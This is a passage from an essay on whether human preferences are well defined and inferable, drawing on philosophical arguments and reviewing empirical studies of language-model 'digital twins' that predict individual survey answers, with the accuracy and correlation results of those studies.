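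Her examples involve renting a flat. One flat is small and tasteful, with a short commute, while another is large and tacky, with a long commute but close to nature. Someone may care about all of these things without a settled way to weigh them against one another. Vague desires are also a problem. If you want a tasteful flat, you shouldn't care about replacing any single ornate golden door handle in a tacky one, because one replacement can't make the flat tasteful. But after enough replacements, the flat may be tasteful, and you will prefer it to the original.

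Thoma's argument goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show that an observer can't work out someone's goals from behavior alone, though a right answer could still exist. If Thoma is right, there may be no answer until the person makes up her mind. This is close to what Dennett's account implies about Joe, but it doesn't require Joe to tell himself a story. Thoma's argument also seems to apply to the version of corrected preferences in *The econ within or the econ above*, which likewise avoids an inner reasoner.

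### Wanting things that may not exist

A further difficulty remains even if someone has a perfectly consistent ranking. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Their values are therefore defined in terms of latent variables in their own models of the world. He calls this the pointers problem because these variables seem to point to things outside the model, although some may point to nothing.

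His example is someone who wants real ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish.

Suppose Joe leaves a slice of cake on his grandmother's grave every Sunday because he wants her ghost to enjoy it. To predict this, an observer needs a variable for Joe's belief in ghosts but doesn't need to share that belief. Joe's habit could be easy to find in the data even though the ghost he cares about doesn't exist.

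The self may be like the ghost. Someone who wants to stay true to her inner self, or wants that self to survive death, has a preference about something in her own model. If Metzinger is right, nothing in the world matches that self. Her preference could still be stable and strongly affect what she does, and she might accept a substitute, such as the survival of the human being she is. But whether the substitute would give her what she wanted depends on how much her idea of a self can change before it becomes an idea of something else.

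Wentworth adds that people's choices can't reveal everything they value, even if they reason perfectly. Joe may hope that strangers on another continent are happy, but if nothing he does could ever affect them, none of his choices will show that hope.

### Whether different minds would divide people up the same way

Wentworth and Lorell mention some evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. However, most of these networks learned from photographs and text that humans produced, using human instruments, about things of roughly human size. The networks may be similar because their training data was similar.

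This is a particular problem for the concept of a person, because human writing is full of names and the word "I". A language model that represents Joe as a single individual may have copied the idea from its training data. Researchers could get better evidence by training a model on silent video from many cafeterias, with no text or labels, and checking whether it developed a variable that kept the same value whenever Joe walked in. Even this model would partly share a human point of view, since people chose where to put the cameras.

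A commenter on *The Plan* objects that love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less natural for AI systems with different kinds of minds. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using examples such as gases, coins and dogs, and rarely dealing with anything as abstract as friendship or loyalty. Its proposed test cases include monogamy, consciousness and a particular dog called Fido, but no particular human being.

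The theorems don't guarantee that natural latents exist. They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data, which two real observers of Joe might not do, and that they agree on how to divide the data into parts. That division can determine whether a person appears in the model at all. If X₁ is Joe's lunches in January and X₂ is his lunches in June, what they have in common is mostly Joe. But if X₁ is Joe's lunches and X₂ is his colleague's lunches on the same days, what they have in common is mostly the menu and the layout of the counter, and no longer includes Joe's own tastes.

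Infante and colleagues find a similar problem in decision theory. They borrow the economist Michael Bacharach's argument that the theory has no "unproblematically given 'same things'". If Joe sees his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", moving the dishes gives him two different options. If he then chooses differently, he looks inconsistent only to someone who has decided that a cake is the same option wherever it stands.

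Dividing the data by person is much less arbitrary than this may suggest, because Joe has a body. Anyone who can follow a moving object can follow him from the door to the counter, and will find that his lunches resemble one another more than they resemble his colleague's. An observer with only a pile of receipts, without names or card numbers, would find it much harder to tell which lunches were his.

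## Language-model replicas of real people

Several research groups have used questionnaires to try something similar to the hypothetical model trained on silent video of Joe's cafeteria. They ask a real person hundreds of questions, hide some of the answers, and have a language model predict the hidden answers from the rest. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin. The twin is a character the model plays, like Gilbert, but it can be compared with a real person. If something lasting about a person affects all their answers, some answers should help predict others, much as redundancy requires of a natural latent.

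The researchers also tell the model which answers come from the same person, so even a perfect twin wouldn't show that a model would identify individual people without being told. An inaccurate twin is hard to interpret too, because the model or the questionnaire could be at fault even if the person has something stable to find.

### How to build and score a twin

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. This took each person almost two and a half hours over four sessions. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, which came from 16 classic experiments on biased judgment and a survey about buying 40 products at various prices. They put each person's other answers into the instructions for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to answer the 88 questions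 as that person.

On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if it matches the person and 0 if it doesn't. On other questions it can get partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of possible answers

If Joe rates a dessert 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his language-model twin rates it 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83 percent. The twins' accuracy averaged 71.7 percent.

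But people don't always repeat their own answers. When the participants answered the 88 questions again in the last session, at least two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. Toubia and colleagues therefore divide the twins' 71.7 percent accuracy by 81.7 percent and report that the twins reached about 88 percent of people's self-consistency. This seems fair, since if Joe answers "cake" one month and "fruit" the next, we can hardly expect his twin to match his answers better than he does himself.

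How consistently a person repeats their own answers is a useful yardstick for a replica's accuracy, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose Joe picks cake on 80 percent of days, at random. His choices on any two days match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a replica that always answers "cake" is right 80 percent of the time.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes language-model twins built from interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and views on society, with follow-up questions. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. *Synthetic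 Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that twins built from both interviews and surveys originally matched people's answers 86 percent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again.

### What the average person would score

A score of 86 or 88 percent makes a replica sound closer to the person than it is. Choosing answers at random on Toubia's questions gives an accuracy of 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of people's self-consistency. The random score is this high because a random answer on a scale is rarely as far from the person's own answer as it could be.

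Predicting the most common answer for everyone does better still. Park and colleagues included this comparison when they repeated their analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below uses a stricter measure than theirs, on which predicting the most common answer scores 0 percent and matching people's own consistency after two weeks scores 100 percent.

| Method | Correct answers | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
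| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin given only demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A twin that had only facts such as a person's age, race and politics did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer, even though it was 76 percent as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. The twins with the most interview and survey data closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. This is good evidence that something individual and lasting lies behind people's answers to these questions.

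Park and colleagues also compared twins with a generic respondent, the same model given no information about anyone. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic respondent 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic respondent 64 percent of the time and with the actual person 73 percent.

Some of the twins' success comes from finding answers in the interviews, which directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Answering this way counts as predicting the person, but it depends more on the person's circumstances than on their character or preferences.

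### Nineteen new studies

Toubia's group then invited its participants back for a much harder test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. Many of the questions were new, so the results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

Hundreds of a person's earlier answers about their personality, reasoning and finances barely improved the twins' accuracy. It was 74.8 percent with all of those answers, 74.6 percent with 14 demographic facts, and 73.4 percent with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9 percent.

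The twins looked somewhat better when Peng and colleagues measured correlation across people, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 with all the earlier answers, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. (The last figure isn't zero because some people saw different versions of a question.)

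Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each answer is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. On a real question about lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent.

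The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to the generic respondent's than to those of the people the twins were supposed to copy.

### Average effects without the individuals

Twins can reproduce people's average behavior even when they mispredict nearly every individual. In a classic experiment on framing, people choose between a safe and a risky way of fighting a disease, and they favor the risky one more when the options are described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved. Toubia's twins showed the same effect, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for the people.

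Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether the twins also showed which people were unusually willing to take risks. They subtracted from each person's answer, Y, the average answer of everyone who saw the same version of the question. They did the same for the twin's answer, Ŷ, and correlated what was left:

ρ = Corr(Y − average Y for that version, Ŷ − average Ŷ for that version)

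For framing, the correlation ρ was 0.003. The twins reproduced the average effect but contained almost no information about who differed from the average. Across 12 experiments the median ρ was 0.028, with one experiment counted as zero because all the twins gave the same answer. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues asked whether language-model twins could replace some of the people in a study. At best, adding twins' answers reduces the variance of an estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they replicate. Making up for one missing participant in ten therefore requires a ρ of about 0.32, which none of the experiments reached.

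They also tested twins on a topic where they expected better results: how warmly Democrats and Republicans regard each other and think the other party regards them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22. This test is less favorable to twins than it looks, because the correlations compare people within a party, so a twin gets no credit for knowing which party someone belongs to.

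A different kind of correlation can hide the problem. It compares Joe with his twin across many questions, instead of many people with their twins on one question. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy paying taxes," so a twin that answered like the average person would correlate well with Joe across such questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds for six models on Toubia's held-out questions. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Accuracy was 68 to 72 percent, about what Toubia found.

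Psychologists also want to know whether a twin's answers measure the same traits as a person's. On a personality questionnaire, the twins' answers often fell into roughly the expected groups, with questions about anxiety going together, for example. But more than half of the questions were tied to their group more strongly or more weakly than in people's answers. A population of twins could therefore look right on average but distort how traits relate to one another.

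### People far from the average

Guessing the average produces the smallest errors for people who are near it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each user. The models were GPT-4 and smaller versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, all old by the time of the study.

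GPT-4's estimates of openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one question at a time. Scores drawn at random from the general population's were off by 0.68. But GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and only 0.2 for the most open quarter. Half of the users scored above 4.25, so a model could produce this pattern by treating everybody as open. Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 when they hadn't seen any posts.

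Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each user's actual personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could turn these into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could play a distinctive person from scores, but it often couldn't infer a user's personality from their posts, which typically totaled about 900 words. The posts may not have contained enough information, or GPT-4 may have missed it.

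### Unstable people or noisy questions

The weak correlations might mean that people have no stable answers for a twin to predict. Retesting people can check this. If a share s of the variance in people's answers is stable and the rest is chance, two answers from the same people, weeks apart, will have a correlation of s. A perfect prediction of the stable part will have a higher correlation with a single answer, √s, because only the answer contains noise. For example, if s is 0.5, a perfect twin should reach a correlation of about 0.71.

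Noise alone could explain Peng's average correlation of 0.20 only if s were about 0.04, which would mean that people's answers were almost unrelated to their own answers a few weeks later. That seems very unlikely across 164 such varied outcomes. Even in people's behavior at a single moment, lasting differences account for 18 to 33 percent of the variation, so a perfect twin could reach a correlation of 0.42 to 0.57.

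Noise may better explain Wang's correlations, since each person answered only one version of an unfamiliar problem. Toubia's participants answered the same version again in the last session, so this can be checked by calculating ρ between their first and second answers. If ρ were near zero for framing too, there would be no stable individual differences for the twins to predict.

Even then, a low retest correlation could mean either that people have no lasting attitude to risk or that they have one that a single question measures badly. Averaging answers to several questions should help only in the second case. Averaging works well for personality. When Park and colleagues averaged answers to many questions into scores for five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5, people's scores moved by only 0.30 points in two weeks. Guessing the sample average for everyone was off by 0.65 points, and the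 best twins were off by 0.47.

Purchases are a clearer case because people answer questions about them consistently. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used the questions about whether people would buy a product at the displayed price, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43. Thirty people gave the same answer in both sessions 85 percent of the time. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers were right 57 percent of the time in one session and 56 percent in the other, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

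People may have answered consistently partly because almost everyone would refuse some of the products, rather than because of individual taste. But that would also have made their answers easy to predict. Either way, instability in people's answers can't explain why the twins did so badly.

### Thin questionnaires or poor models

Deng and colleagues found that a person's other answers did contain information about whether they buy juice, so the twins failed at least partly because the model didn't use it well. They used a language model to search for the earlier questions that mattered most, and it selected seven: four about restraint in spending and three about avoiding popular brands. Twins given only these seven answers, with rules for applying them, were right 62 to 63 percent of the time. Larger models that read the full set of answers didn't do significantly better.

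The improvement closes only about a fifth of the gap between the original twins and people's own consistency. Part of the improvement may also come from capturing how people in general respond to prices rather than how each individual does, because Deng and colleagues developed the rules using other people's answers to similar questions.

Park's study is better evidence that models fail to use information about individuals. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, predicted people's answers correctly 69.0 percent of the time when given their interviews and surveys. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2 percent, about four points below people's own consistency. When trained with demographics alone, it reached 62.2 percent, so most of its success came from what the interviews and surveys revealed about each person.

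Models also have trouble excluding knowledge that the person they imitate may lack. When people estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand affects their guesses, but almost 99 percent of Toubia's twins gave the correct answer, 54. The twins also differed from people on a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of the people refused it, compared with 4 percent of the twins. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any setup was 0.23.

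Replicas can also be less accurate when they are based on short questionnaires. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German survey that has followed households for decades. With 38 basic facts about each person, one version of the model Qwen 3 reached an average correlation of 0.30 across people. With 728 further answers, the same model reached 0.59 on the same questions. Adding the answers that varied most between people first made no clear difference compared with adding answers at random.

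The German researchers achieved a correlation of 0.59, far above Peng's 0.20, with smaller models, so neither weak models nor unstable people can fully explain Peng's result. But the questions were very different. Most of the German ones concerned matters such as work, housing, income and migration, which change slowly and depend on one another. Knowing someone's job helps a lot in predicting their income, but very little in predicting whether they would share a particular news article. Zhang and Ma likewise found that twins predicted answers to a personality test much better when they had answers to related questions, and that a selection of the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as all of them.

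The four explanations therefore apply to different questions. People's answers about politics, religion and their circumstances are stable enough for a good twin to predict many of them. People are also consistent in their purchases, but the twins miss most of what makes them consistent. For one-off puzzles about risk, it is still possible that there is little to predict.

### Whether the twins find preferences

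Even Kinzinger and Hartmann's best twins are weak evidence about preferences, because only seven of the 183 questions they answered were about attitudes, values or personality. A twin could correctly predict Joe's circumstances, such as his rent and working hours, without predicting what he wants.

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, looked for preferences more directly. They had a model sort the earlier answers of 100 of Toubia's participants into three profiles. The first described the person's background, including their knowledge and beliefs. The second covered how they make decisions, such as whether they think things through or want a quick answer. The third covered what they value, including their budget, patience, attitude to risk and what they would pay for things.

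Adding the values profile to the other two raised the twins' overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with one model and 1.2 with another. Accuracy on purchases alone rose by 3.4 and 2.6 points. Accuracy on the experiments about biased judgment did not rise significantly. Adding the profile of how a person decides did not significantly change accuracy overall or on purchases.

This is some evidence that what people value is a useful variable in its own right and that, as one would expect, it matters when they decide what to buy. But the gains are small, and purchases make up a third of the items in the overall score though they are only one of 17 tasks. Ye and colleagues also point out that the twins with a values profile had more relevant information. Some of it was about what people would pay, which is close to the answer the twins had to predict.

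Games with real money would be a better test of what people want, because a choice costs them something. In one such game, Park's participants decided how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices in the games differed from their own choices two weeks later by an average of 0.21. Guessing the sample average for everyone was off by 0.28, so people's choices had some individual stability. But twins given both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, slightly worse than those given only demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

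Twins can also make people's preferences look more consistent than they are. Toubia's participants did a version of the Allais experiment, the one that K.C. did, but each of them saw only one of the two problems. Under economists' standard theory, the two groups should have chosen the safer option about equally often, but they didn't. The twins all chose the safer option, whichever problem they saw, so their answers didn't show this departure from the theory.
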